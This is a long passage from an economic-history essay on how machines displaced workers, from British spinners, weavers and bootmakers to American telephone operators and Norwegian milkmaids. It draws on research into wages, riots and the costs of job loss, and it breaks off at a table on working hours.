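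Land ownership seems to have mattered more than machine ownership. In Telangana, village governments owned the drum seeders and charged little for them, but most of the benefit went to farmers through lower wage bills. More than half of the women who worked as farm labourers came from households with some land, so their families could gain as farmers while losing as labourers, but landless families could only lose. American tenants in the 1930s were in a similar position because they had no right to stay on the farm and live off it.

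Whether mechanisation moves workers out of farming also depends on the type of technology. Yao describes a 2016 model by Bustos and co-authors in which a machine that makes each worker more productive frees workers from farming only if farmers can't easily use the extra labour on the same land. A technology that makes each acre more productive, for example by allowing better-timed planting, can draw workers back into farming. Some mechanisation does both, which may be one reason Chinese men returned to the fields.

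Results can also improve after a poor first few years. Italian farmers gave up transplanting rice by hand in the 1950s, and Brownstone cites research suggesting that women in the rice regions were eventually more likely to be in the labour force. The same may happen for the women who lost the work in Telangana, but they would need other employers nearby.

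## Spinners, weavers and bootmakers in industrial Britain

Much like the rice transplanters of Telangana, the women who spun yarn by hand in eighteenth-century Britain did low-paid work near home until a machine took it over, and most had few other employers within reach. The machines that ruined the spinners made handloom weavers prosperous for a generation, until power looms ruined the weavers too. Machines later took over bootmaking as well, but most bootmakers kept their trade.

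### Hand spinning

Spinners twist raw wool, cotton or flax into yarn, which weavers make into cloth. In 1770 women and children spun at home on spinning wheels for merchants, who supplied the fibre and paid by the amount spun. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider's summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people did this work, or 8 per cent of Britain's population. Probably only farming employed more. Many spinners did this work for only part of the year. A woman might work in the fields in summer and spin in winter, when farmers had no work for her.

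Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. Acemoglu and Johnson report that machines had cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and to 300 by about 1795. Mechanized spinning of wool and flax came later.

Nobody collected unemployment statistics then, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. Around 1770 the farming writer Arthur Young toured England and noted what work women did. He found jobs widely available and recorded spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, under which parishes supported their poor, asked parishes what work women could get. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14 per cent reported no work for women and 34 per cent reported little or irregular work. In 19 per cent the work was seasonal, and some of these parishes also said it was scarce.

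To check that work had really declined, Schneider compared the places that appear in both sources. Around 1770, all of them had work for women, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40 per cent had spinning. By 1834, none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

This is good evidence that women's work became scarcer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the machines, because grain farms also needed fewer workers in these decades, as Humphries and Schneider (2018) acknowledge in *Stranded spinsters*. The best evidence that the machines contributed is that a number of parishes complained about the loss of spinning although the commission had not asked about it. However, at least a third of the parishes reported none of these problems.

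The timing is less certain. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects on women and their households to the 1780s. Yet when Frederick Eden surveyed the poor in 1797, he found only a few places where work was scarce or seasonal. Eden covered fewer places than Young, and many women were still spinning wool and flax, so the worst losses may have come after 1800.

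Factories paid about twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, but few hand spinners could take the jobs. The early mills stood beside rivers in places like the Peak District, while the spinners lived all over the country. Mill owners also wanted many women and children but few men. A farm labourer's wife who moved to a mill might have doubled her pay while her husband lost his job. In 1851 the new factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find another kind of work.

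Weaving took in less than a third of the country's displaced spinners. The number of cotton handloom weavers grew by only about 200,000 between 1780 and 1820, too few to account for a third of the spinners even if all the new weavers had been spinners. J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that the growth of trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners, mostly into weaving. That may be right for Lancashire, where the cotton weavers lived, but it can't be right for the whole country.

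Some women may have given up paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, but this hardly explains the parishes that reported having no work for women. Humphries and Schneider argue that families often came to depend on the husband's wage alone when wives lost their spinning work, before men earned enough to support a family. Many of these families needed poor relief.

Most of the women without work in 1834 had probably never made a living from spinning. A woman who was 20 in 1780 would have been 74 by then. The later losses therefore fell largely on the daughters and granddaughters who would have spun if the work had still existed.

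Historians disagree about how much income the spinners lost. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that their high pay made the machines worth inventing, while Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Wages at the Wheel*, reject the claim that they were well paid. If Humphries and Schneider are right, each woman lost less money than Allen's account implies, though a poor family would have missed even a small sum. Both sides agree that the machines caused unemployment. Allen quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who visited a Gloucestershire village in the 1820s after it had lost its wool spinning and heard that the women and girls were now a "surplus popalashon".

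### Handloom weaving

Machines made yarn cheap, but people still had to weave it, so the demand for weavers soared. Weaving was easy to learn, and a family could do it at home with little equipment. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites estimates that Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805. Prices also rose during the wars with France, so their real gain was smaller but still large. A weaver earned about as much as a building labourer in 1770, and two or three times as much in the best years.

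Allen (2016) argues in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that this prosperity helped destroy handloom weaving. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. It passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employ women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Another new machine stiffened the yarn before weaving, which allowed one weaver with an assistant to run two looms.

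Allen calculated how fast a power loom had to be to earn its owner a normal profit. At handloom weavers' actual earnings, a standard piece of cloth sold for 279 pence, and a loom needed to make only 36 to 38 passes a minute. If the weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, the cloth would have sold for 249 pence, and a loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute. Allen thinks inventors did not reach that speed until 1822. Perhaps nobody would have paid for two more decades of development without any sales.

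Irish linen provides some support. Ulster's manufacturers could have used power looms with minor changes, but they still relied on handloom weavers in the 1840s, when a man would work for a shilling a day. After the Famine reduced the population and wages rose, they began to install power looms.

British cotton weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence by 1830, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Allen blames the power loom and dates the collapse to the 1820s. But Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real wages had already more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when, by Allen's account, few firms had power looms. Something else must have started the fall, and the power loom then prevented a recovery. One likely cause of the initial fall is that the number of weavers grew more than sixfold between 1780 and 1820.

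For years, many handloom weavers stayed in the trade as their earnings fell. Their number was near its peak in 1820, so a count of jobs alone would have given little sign of trouble. By the middle of the century, building labourers were earning three to four times as much as the remaining weavers.

### Bootmaking

In 1851 about 220,000 people in England, roughly one worker in thirty, made boots, mostly by hand. In the late 1850s manufacturers began using sewing machines that could stitch heavy leather. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, workers with the new technology could produce more than four times as much as those using the old methods. In 1911 the trade still employed about 213,000 people.

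The economic historian Hillary Vipond has studied the changes within that steady total, using more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. Census takers asked people to describe their work, but most earlier researchers could only count everyone in the trade together. Vipond sorted the original answers by task, as she explains in the Economic History Society's *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, so she could tell a cordwainer, who made boots by hand, from a riveter or machine operator in a factory.

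She found in a 2026 paper that about 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. But machines rarely displaced artisans who were already working. The old crafts shrank mainly because young men stopped entering them.

It helped that customers bought more boots as they became cheaper. England's population also roughly doubled over the period, so the market would have grown even at the old price. Bootmaking's share of all jobs fell by about half. The change was also slow, which Vipond thinks mattered a great deal because older craftsmen could carry on while their sons chose other trades.

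The new jobs were often far from the old ones. Almost every county lost hand bootmakers, and nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. Villages lost the trade, though a bootmaker's son could probably move to Northampton more easily than his father could.

Women seem to have done worse than men. Binders, mostly women, sewed the upper parts of boots by hand, the first job that the sewing machine took over. Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, reported that nearly every county lost 90 per cent of its binders. She made a preliminary estimate that the machines put about 30,000 women out of work. The later finding about incumbents may describe the men better than the women.

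The census was also taken only once every ten years, so it missed the unemployment of a man who lost his job in 1862 and found another in 1864. It didn't record pay either. A bootmaker who still called himself a cordwainer in 1881 had kept his occupation, but he may have been earning much less, like the handloom weavers still working in 1830, whose pay had collapsed.

| | Hand spinning | Handloom weaving | Hand bootmaking |
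|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the decline | 700,000 (about 1770) | 240,000 (1820) | 220,000 in the whole trade (1851) |
| Improvement in the machines | Output per worker up more than 100 times, 1760–1830 | Loom speed up nearly four times, 1803–1842 | Output per worker up more than four times |
| New jobs in the same industry | Far fewer, in distant mills | Fewer, often for women at lower pay | Almost as many, half of them in two counties |
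| Main losers | Women and their daughters | Men already in the trade | Young men, and probably women binders |

Output per worker rose far more in spinning than in bootmaking, which explains much of the difference between the two trades. By Bessen's rule, an industry keeps all its workers only if sales rise as fast as output per worker. Families could easily buy several times as many boots when boots became cheap, but for all the spinners to keep their work, customers would have had to buy a hundred times as much yarn within a lifetime.

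### Machine-breaking and riots

Workers often fought the machines, and their protests are some of the best evidence of what they thought they were losing. People attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and the Luddites, textile workers known for breaking machinery, were active from 1811 to 1816. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes the Luddites as resisting the "real or perceived" replacement of workers. The distinction matters because weavers' real wages were falling in those years, but power looms had so far caused little of the decline.

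The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, the largest wave of unrest in English history, give clearer evidence. Farm labourers had traditionally earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating the grain loose with a hand-held flail. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

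Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines using farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a known machine and in 13.6 per cent of the others.

Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Before 1830 the two kinds of parish had similar amounts of unrest, which makes it less likely that soil affected riots in some other way.

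By this method, each extra recorded machine caused about 6.5 more riots, whereas the simple comparison gave fewer than 0.4. The larger number probably exaggerates the effect of a single machine, because most machines went unrecorded. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 were places where one had been advertised in a newspaper. If about one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and each real machine caused about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

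A poor harvest in 1830 may also explain part of it. Less wheat meant less threshing, which would have hurt labourers most in the wheat parishes that also had the most machines.

Unemployment followed the same pattern as the riots. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment at 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures look like the excess over summer unemployment, since their average for winter alone is 12.8 per cent. Machines had no clear effect on unemployment in summer, when nobody threshed. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to industrial towns, where labourers could more easily find other work.

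Protest is a poor measure of how much people lost, though. Bootmakers in at least one district struck for more than a year against a machine that displaced few of them. Spinners lost far more, yet the Hammonds found no further attempts to stop spinning machines after riots in 1779. They took this as a sign that the spinners had found other work, but it may only show that women working alone in scattered cottages found it hard to organise.

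### How long workers waited for higher wages

Everyone who bought cotton cloth gained from these machines. Most British workers eventually earned far more than their grandparents had, but that increase may have taken longer than a working life to arrive. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers.

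Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to the large amount of capital the new technology needed. Machines made investment more profitable, and the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent. Owners saved much of that profit and used it to build more mills and machines. Around the middle of the century there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, and from then on wages rose along with output. In his account, the profits made during this painful pause also paid for the later growth.

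The 12 per cent figure comes from Charles Feinstein. Other historians have built rival series with different estimates of earnings and prices. Crafts collects the main series.

| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also lowers the estimate of growth in output per worker from 46 to about 38 per cent. With this lower estimate, Gregory Clark's figures show no pause, because wages grew faster than output. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's figures show wages almost keeping up with output. Allen and Crafts both reject Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, with growing inequality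 between workers.

Crafts accepts Allen's wage series, but his main objection is that it can't show whether owners took a larger share of national income.

In an invented example, a worker earns £30 a year and makes cloth that sells for £60. A machine doubles his output, competition halves the price of cloth, and his pay stays at £30. A year's cloth still sells for £60, so he still receives half of its value. But if the price of bread hasn't changed, he can buy no more bread than before, and the gain has gone to people who buy cloth.

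Something like this happened in Britain, where cotton cloth and other manufactured goods became much cheaper but workers spent much of their pay on food and rent. Crafts found that wages, measured against the price of everything Britain produced, roughly kept pace with output per worker over the whole period. Workers' share of national income therefore changed little.

| Year | Workers' share, Allen | Workers' share, Crafts | Profits' share, Allen | Profits' share, Crafts |
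|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 38.5% | 28.3% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 47.1% | 31.3% |

The estimates match in 1800 because Crafts took Allen's figure as his starting point. Profits grew in both accounts, but in Crafts's version they grew at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent between 1770 and 1860.

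Crafts has the better case on who received the income, because he could use newer data on prices and output. But a family would have judged whether it was better off by what its wages could buy. Even in Crafts's figures, real wages rose only 14 per cent between 1770 and 1830, by which time somebody who started work at 15 in 1770 would have been 75. Real wages then rose 30 per cent in the next twenty years.

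Part of the gain also went abroad. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports fell so far that a given quantity bought about 44 per cent fewer imports. This hurt British workers but helped foreign customers, who also count in judging whether machines were good for humanity.

Without the new technology, British workers might have done worse still. The population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the older economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts estimates that growth this fast would once have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. They rose by 12 per cent instead. Machines can't explain the whole difference, because other things had changed too, but this comparison is a fairer test of their effect than simply comparing wages before and after.

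Wage series also make the period look better than it was, because they cover only people in work and leave out the income a woman loses when her work disappears. Suppose a farm labourer earns 10 shillings a week and his wife and children earn 2.5 shillings by spinning. If the spinning disappears and his real wage rises by 12 per cent, the family's income falls from 12.5 to 11.2 shillings. His wage would have to rise by 25 per cent to make up for the loss. By 1840 the family would be slightly better off on Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, and about a tenth poorer on Feinstein's.

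### Did workers need political power?

Acemoglu and Johnson think the long wait had political as well as economic causes. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together over pay. In 1819, at a time of great anger among the weavers, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in the Peterloo Massacre. In their view, workers are likely to share the gains from machines only if demand for their labour rises, through new tasks or extra hiring in related trades, as when cheap yarn created work for weavers. Workers also need enough power to claim part of the profit.

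Acemoglu and Johnson also take up the historian E. P. Thompson's argument that wages leave out much of the harm. Weavers and spinners working at home had set their own hours. Factory workers put in long, monotonous days under close supervision, often in unhealthy buildings and overcrowded towns, so a family could have been worse off even if its real income stayed the same.

The argument about working conditions is convincing, but the dates weaken the argument about wages. Real wages were rising quickly by the 1840s, but most working men still couldn't vote in the 1860s. Allen's model produces the same turning point without any change in politics. Cheaper food after the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 may also have helped raise real wages.

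The political system also cannot explain why some trades did so much better than others. Building labourers had no more votes than weavers, but demand for their work was stronger, so their real pay rose steadily while the weavers' collapsed.

Political power might have mattered more for the people who had already lost their work. In 1780 Parliament investigated the distress that spinning machines were causing in Lancashire, but the government did nothing about it. A pamphlet that year proposed taxing the machines, possibly the first proposal of its kind. Many parishes had reported too little work for women before Parliament rewrote the Poor Law in 1834. Parliament mainly wanted to spend less on the poor, and it made only half-hearted efforts to help families move to the factory districts.

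## Workers in the job and workers not yet hired: telephone operators and dairy workers

Victorian bootmaking lost most of its hand craftsmen with few dismissals, because young men stopped joining the trade while older ones kept working. In any occupation, some workers retire, marry, fall ill or find better work each year, and an employer who needs fewer people can leave their jobs unfilled. Employers have to dismiss workers only if jobs disappear faster than people leave.

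Suppose 1,000 people work in a trade and 4 per cent of them leave each year for reasons of their own. A machine then halves the number of jobs, which falls by the same percentage every year. If the halving takes 20 years, the yearly fall is

1 − 0.5^(1/20) = 3.4 per cent

In the first year 34 jobs disappear and 40 people leave, so employers hire 6 recruits. If the number of jobs halves in 5 years instead, it falls by 12.9 per cent a year. In the first year 129 jobs then disappear and 40 people leave, so employers dismiss 89.

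| Over the whole period | Half the jobs go in 20 years | Half the jobs go in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 500 | 500 |
| People who leave of their own accord | 587 | 155 |
| People dismissed | 0 | 345 |
| Recruits | 87 | 0 |
| Recruits if the trade had kept its size | 800 | 200 |

At this exit rate, employers can avoid dismissals only if the halving takes about 17 years or more.

Even in the slow decline, 713 young people who would have joined the trade over the 20 years have to do something else. Whether they are worse off depends on what other work they find, and the daughters of Britain's hand spinners found very little.

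An average exit rate can also be misleading. If most of the workers who leave are beginners, an employer can shrink the workforce quickly at first by not replacing them, but those who remain will mostly be long-serving workers who had no plans to leave.

### The operators who were already there

In the early twentieth century, Americans made telephone calls through an operator, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Most operators were young women, and most worked for AT&T, which ran most of the network. Their turnover reached 40 per cent a year. At that rate, half of them would have left within about 16 months, so they should have been among the easiest workers to replace with machines without hurting anyone.

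In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. AT&T adopted the technology slowly. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of its system in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, and the last manual exchange operated until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross argue elsewhere that adoption was slow partly because nearly every other part of the business had developed around the operators. In any one town, though, the change was sudden. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboards in a few minutes.

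National census totals look much like the slow decline in the example. Between 1930 and 1940 the number of operators in the telephone industry fell from 182,000 to 153,000. The number who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. The companies still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries, and they preferred experienced ones.

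These totals can't show what happened to individual women. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's switch to dial. The dates varied for reasons largely unrelated to the local demand for labour. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross concentrated on cities with no more than 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once.

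Women who changed their names when they married were hard to trace from one census to the next, so the researchers used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants had already linked census records to the right woman. This gave them about 27,000 operators, followed from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in her neighbourhood, and then compared cities that had automated their telephone exchanges with cities that had not.

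The table shows the effect of a changeover on women who had been operators at the start of the decade. An asterisk means the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The last two columns cover only women who were still working.

| Age at the start | Still a telephone operator | In any work | Usual pay in her occupation | In a lower-paid occupation than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
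| 16–20 | −5.0 points | −2.8 points* | −5.9% | +6.2 points* |
| 21–25 | −8.3 points | −3.2 points* | −6.4% | +18.6 points |
| 26 and over | −12.0 points | −7.5 points | −2.6%* | +6.1 points* |
| All | −8.1 points | −3.6 points | −5.4% | +10.1 points |

Among operators over 25, seven or eight more in every hundred were out of work ten years later. That is more than half of those whom automation had moved out of operating jobs. Some may have married instead of working, since unmarried women in this group became about 6 percentage points more likely to marry, but that estimate is weak. Younger operators mostly kept working, but in occupations that paid somewhat less.

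The effects are modest partly because so many operators would have left anyway, since turnover across the workforce was 40 per cent. For the older women, though, the job was a career. Without a changeover, they were about 40 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be working as telephone operators ten years later, so the high overall turnover did not protect them.

Censuses ten years apart would also miss most of what happened to operators soon after they were displaced. A 1933 government survey, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, traced 78 of them in two cities about a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 were not working. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before. The pay column also doesn't show what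 each woman earned, because it uses the typical earnings of each occupation in 1940.

### The girls who never became operators

About 14 per cent of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point, so the changeover closed off a common first job. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent straight away.

Yet the share of young women in work hardly changed. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate a change of +0.03 percentage points, against a loss of operator jobs equal to 0.66 points. The 95 per cent range runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, which only just includes the 0.66-point fall that would be expected if no other jobs had replaced the ones lost.

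The jobs that young women took instead make that unlikely. For every 100 fewer young women working as operators, about 34 more worked as typists and secretaries, 54 more in restaurants and 8 more in beauty parlours.

However, waitresses earned less than operators. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that women aged 19 to 22 ended up in jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in worse-paid ones. The later article estimates that typical occupational pay fell by 1.9 per cent for all working women aged 16 to 20. The true fall was probably smaller, because fewer than 2 per cent of their jobs had gone, and each would-be operator would have had to lose about as much as the average woman in this group earned.

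Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women who had become easier to hire. A doctor who used to lose every applicant to the telephone company, for example, could now hire a stenographer. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the new jobs, because companies usually raised their charges when dial service arrived. The productivity effect was also tiny, since Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dial service saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had never employed a secretary before, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of reinstatement. But restaurants supplied more of the replacement jobs than offices did, and the study found no such spread into new industries for restaurant work.

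The adjustment also depended on the times. In cities where the Depression was most severe, the changeover did reduce young women's employment.

### Milkmaids in Norway

Norwegian farm families treated milking as women's work, and young women commonly did it for wages until they married. One person could milk seven or eight cows an hour by hand, or 30 with machines in a well-equipped milking parlour. Norway lifted its restrictions on imported farm equipment in 1951, and a milking machine cost only about half a male farm servant's yearly pay. *Gender-Biased Technological Change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, 2023) reports that the number of milking machines rose from 6,357 to 39,924 during the 1950s. Between 1948 and 1961 the number of women hired for farm work fell by 80 per cent.

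That is a fall of nearly 12 per cent a year, close to the fast decline in the example. But if a typical milkmaid worked for ten years before marrying, about a tenth would have left each year anyway, and farmers could have made most of the reduction by not replacing them.

Norway gives every resident a permanent registration number, so researchers can track people even if they change their surname. The published version of the study followed about 725,000 men and women, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026). The economists took people who had been 16 to 25 in places with many cows per farm before the machines came, and compared them with people of the same age in places with few cows per farm.

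Yearly income records begin only in 1967, so the evidence on early losses comes from women who turned 16 in 1970. In the 2023 version, those from areas more exposed to the machines had incomes 26 to 36 per cent lower in the first three years. After ten years there was no clear difference, and after twenty their incomes were about 25 per cent higher.

The early figure needs care. Ager and colleagues measured income as the logarithm of one plus income, so that women with no income could stay in the sample. On this scale a woman who goes from 20,000 kroner to nothing falls by 9.9 units. After three years, 3 per cent more women in the exposed areas had no income, and

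0.03 × 9.9 = 0.30

which is a measured fall of about 26 per cent even if nobody with a job took a pay cut. Some of those women were unemployed, but others were at school, which is hardly the same kind of loss.

The published version avoids this problem by using each woman's rank in the income distribution, and it still finds an early fall. During the first five years, women dropped 4 to 13 percentile ranks for each extra machine per farm. But the average rural municipality had only seven machines per 100 farms over the whole period, and ten more per 100 farms would mean a drop of about one rank or less. The reversal began around the fifteenth year.

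The 2023 version measured income in middle age for the full set of women. One standard deviation more exposure made a woman about 2 percentage points less likely to work in farming later, a fall of a fifth, and moved her up one percentile in income. If only those 2 women in every 100 had gained, each would have had to rise 50 percentiles on average. So the benefit probably also reached women who would otherwise have married and stayed in the countryside without paid work.

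The women gained because they left for towns with colleges, stayed longer in education and took skilled jobs, many of them in the public sector. Men were more likely to find other work nearby in forestry, fishing or construction, and their incomes did not clearly change. *技術革新は女性の労働をどう変えたか？* (孔, 2026), a Japanese review of the published article, adds that the women had fewer children and had them later. The effects were concentrated among women aged 16 to 25. There was hardly any effect on women aged 36 to 45, some of whom did more farm work than before.

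The women's children seem to have gained too. In the 2023 version, the children of women from exposed areas had more schooling and higher incomes as adults. By contrast, studies of job loss usually find that the children of displaced workers do worse.

Ager and colleagues argue that the women had not already taken better jobs in town because leaving meant giving up family and neighbours who helped in hard times, and paying for an education before earning anything from it. On their account, losing the milking job made leaving the better choice. That is plausible, but it also means that a woman who earned more at 45 because she had to leave home at 18 gained less than her income suggests, since she still bore those losses.

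The study compares all women of the right age in each area, whether or not they ever milked cows for pay, so not all of them were milkmaids who lost their jobs. Those who turned 16 in 1970 were just entering the workforce. The study shows that young women did well in the long run when this job disappeared. They were lucky in their timing, since Norway's economy was growing by about 4 per cent a year after the war and the welfare state was soon hiring teachers and carers. The rice transplanters of Telangana had no such employers to go to.

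### Older factory workers

The contrast between young and old also appears among American factory workers. Bart Hobijn and Robert Kaplan's *Occupational switching during the second industrial revolution* sorts them into labourers, operatives who ran machines, skilled craftsmen, and a group of office, professional, sales and managerial workers. The table shows where they were ten years later.

| Starting job and age | Labourer, 1860–80 | Labourer, 1910–40 | Office, professional, sales or managerial, 1910–40 |
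|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives, 20–29 | 2.8% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Operatives, 45–69 | 2.7% | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| Craftsmen, 20–29 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 17.6% |
| Craftsmen, 45–69 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 11.4% |

Older operatives fell into labouring more often than younger ones in 1910–40, but there was no real difference in 1860–80. Older craftsmen fell into labouring less often than younger craftsmen in both periods. In 1910–40, about 65 per cent of older craftsmen were still craftsmen ten years later, compared with 49 per cent of younger ones. The evidence is stronger that young workers moved into the growing occupations.

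These figures do not isolate the effect of the machines, because Hobijn and Kaplan did not compare workers whose jobs were mechanised with workers whose jobs were not. The figures also omit people who had stopped working, including many of the older operators.

### What losing a job costs

Historical censuses contain little information on earnings, so the best measures of how much workers lose when they are displaced come from payroll records from the 1970s onward. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left firms that were shrinking sharply. These workers earned an average of 25 per cent less a year than similar workers who kept their jobs, and the loss persisted more than five years later. Even those who found work in a similar firm lost a substantial amount.

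In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up such losses over twenty years for American men, giving each later year slightly less weight. The total depended heavily on when a man lost his job.

| National unemployment when he lost his job | Loss, in years of his former earnings | Loss for a man who had earned $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 1.4 | $70,000 |
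| Above 8% | 2.8 | $140,000 |

These numbers give an estimate of the earnings lost when automation happens quickly. If each of the 345 people dismissed in the five-year example lost 1.4 years of earnings, together they would lose 483 years' pay, or 966 if the dismissals came in a bad recession. In the twenty-year example nobody is dismissed, so there is no such loss.

Some displaced workers die sooner. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania records with death records. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after they lost their jobs was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. An expected risk of 3 in 1,000, for example, would rise to between 4.5 and 6 in 1,000. Twenty years later, the death rate was still 10 to 15 per cent higher than expected. If that excess lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1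 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Mortality rose more among men who lost more income, and the researchers found no sign that the increase arose merely because firms had laid off sicker men.

Most of these workers did not lose their jobs to a machine, but technology still matters afterwards because it changes the skills employers want. J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how far each occupation had come to require new skills. They attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to such changes. A bookkeeper whose firm closes for an unrelated reason may find that every vacancy now requires software she can't use, and take a worse-paid job that doesn't. The figure is a share of lost earnings and doesn't mean that technology caused 45 per cent of layoffs.

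The Pennsylvania figures would probably overstate some losses if applied to past farmhands and operators. The studies covered workers with years of service at one firm, who had the most seniority and firm-specific skill to lose. A hired man who changed farms every spring had little of either. Mass layoffs also leave many people in a town looking for the same jobs, and often come when the whole local industry is failing. A farmer who bought a tractor might let one man go in a county that was otherwise doing well.

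Other differences work in the opposite direction. A steelworker who loses his job at one mill may find work at another, but a telephone operator whose occupation has disappeared has no other exchange to apply to. Jacobson and colleagues included only people with some earnings every year, which leaves out those who never worked again. Workers in the 1980s had unemployment insurance and could expect a public pension, while a farmhand in 1925 had neither.

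Historical studies that measure losses by workers' occupations also miss pay cuts within an occupation. A machinist who loses a well-paid job and takes a lower-paid machinist's job elsewhere shows no loss on that measure, and the Pennsylvania workers lost a great deal in that way. The operators' 5 per cent loss and the roughly 10 per cent loss that French found for displaced farmhands are therefore not directly comparable with Pennsylvania's 25 per cent.

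## Shorter hours and retirement: free time or lost work

Time away from work meant years of lower earnings for the Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs, but for pensioners and families on paid holidays it is one of the main benefits of living in a rich country. Workers in rich countries now work roughly half as many hours a year as they did in 1870, and most men there stop working long before they die. Whether this is a gain from labour-saving technology depends on whether people wanted the time off and whether the technology made it possible.

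### Working hours since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, estimated yearly hours per worker in 14 countries. The average fell from 3,131 hours in 1870 to 1,627 in 2000. The table shows four of these countries, with a later figure for each from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The later figures for the United States and Germany are for 2023 and come from Databoks' *Mexico, an OECD Country with the Longest Working Hours*. Those for Britain and France are for 2016 and come from JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026).

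| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
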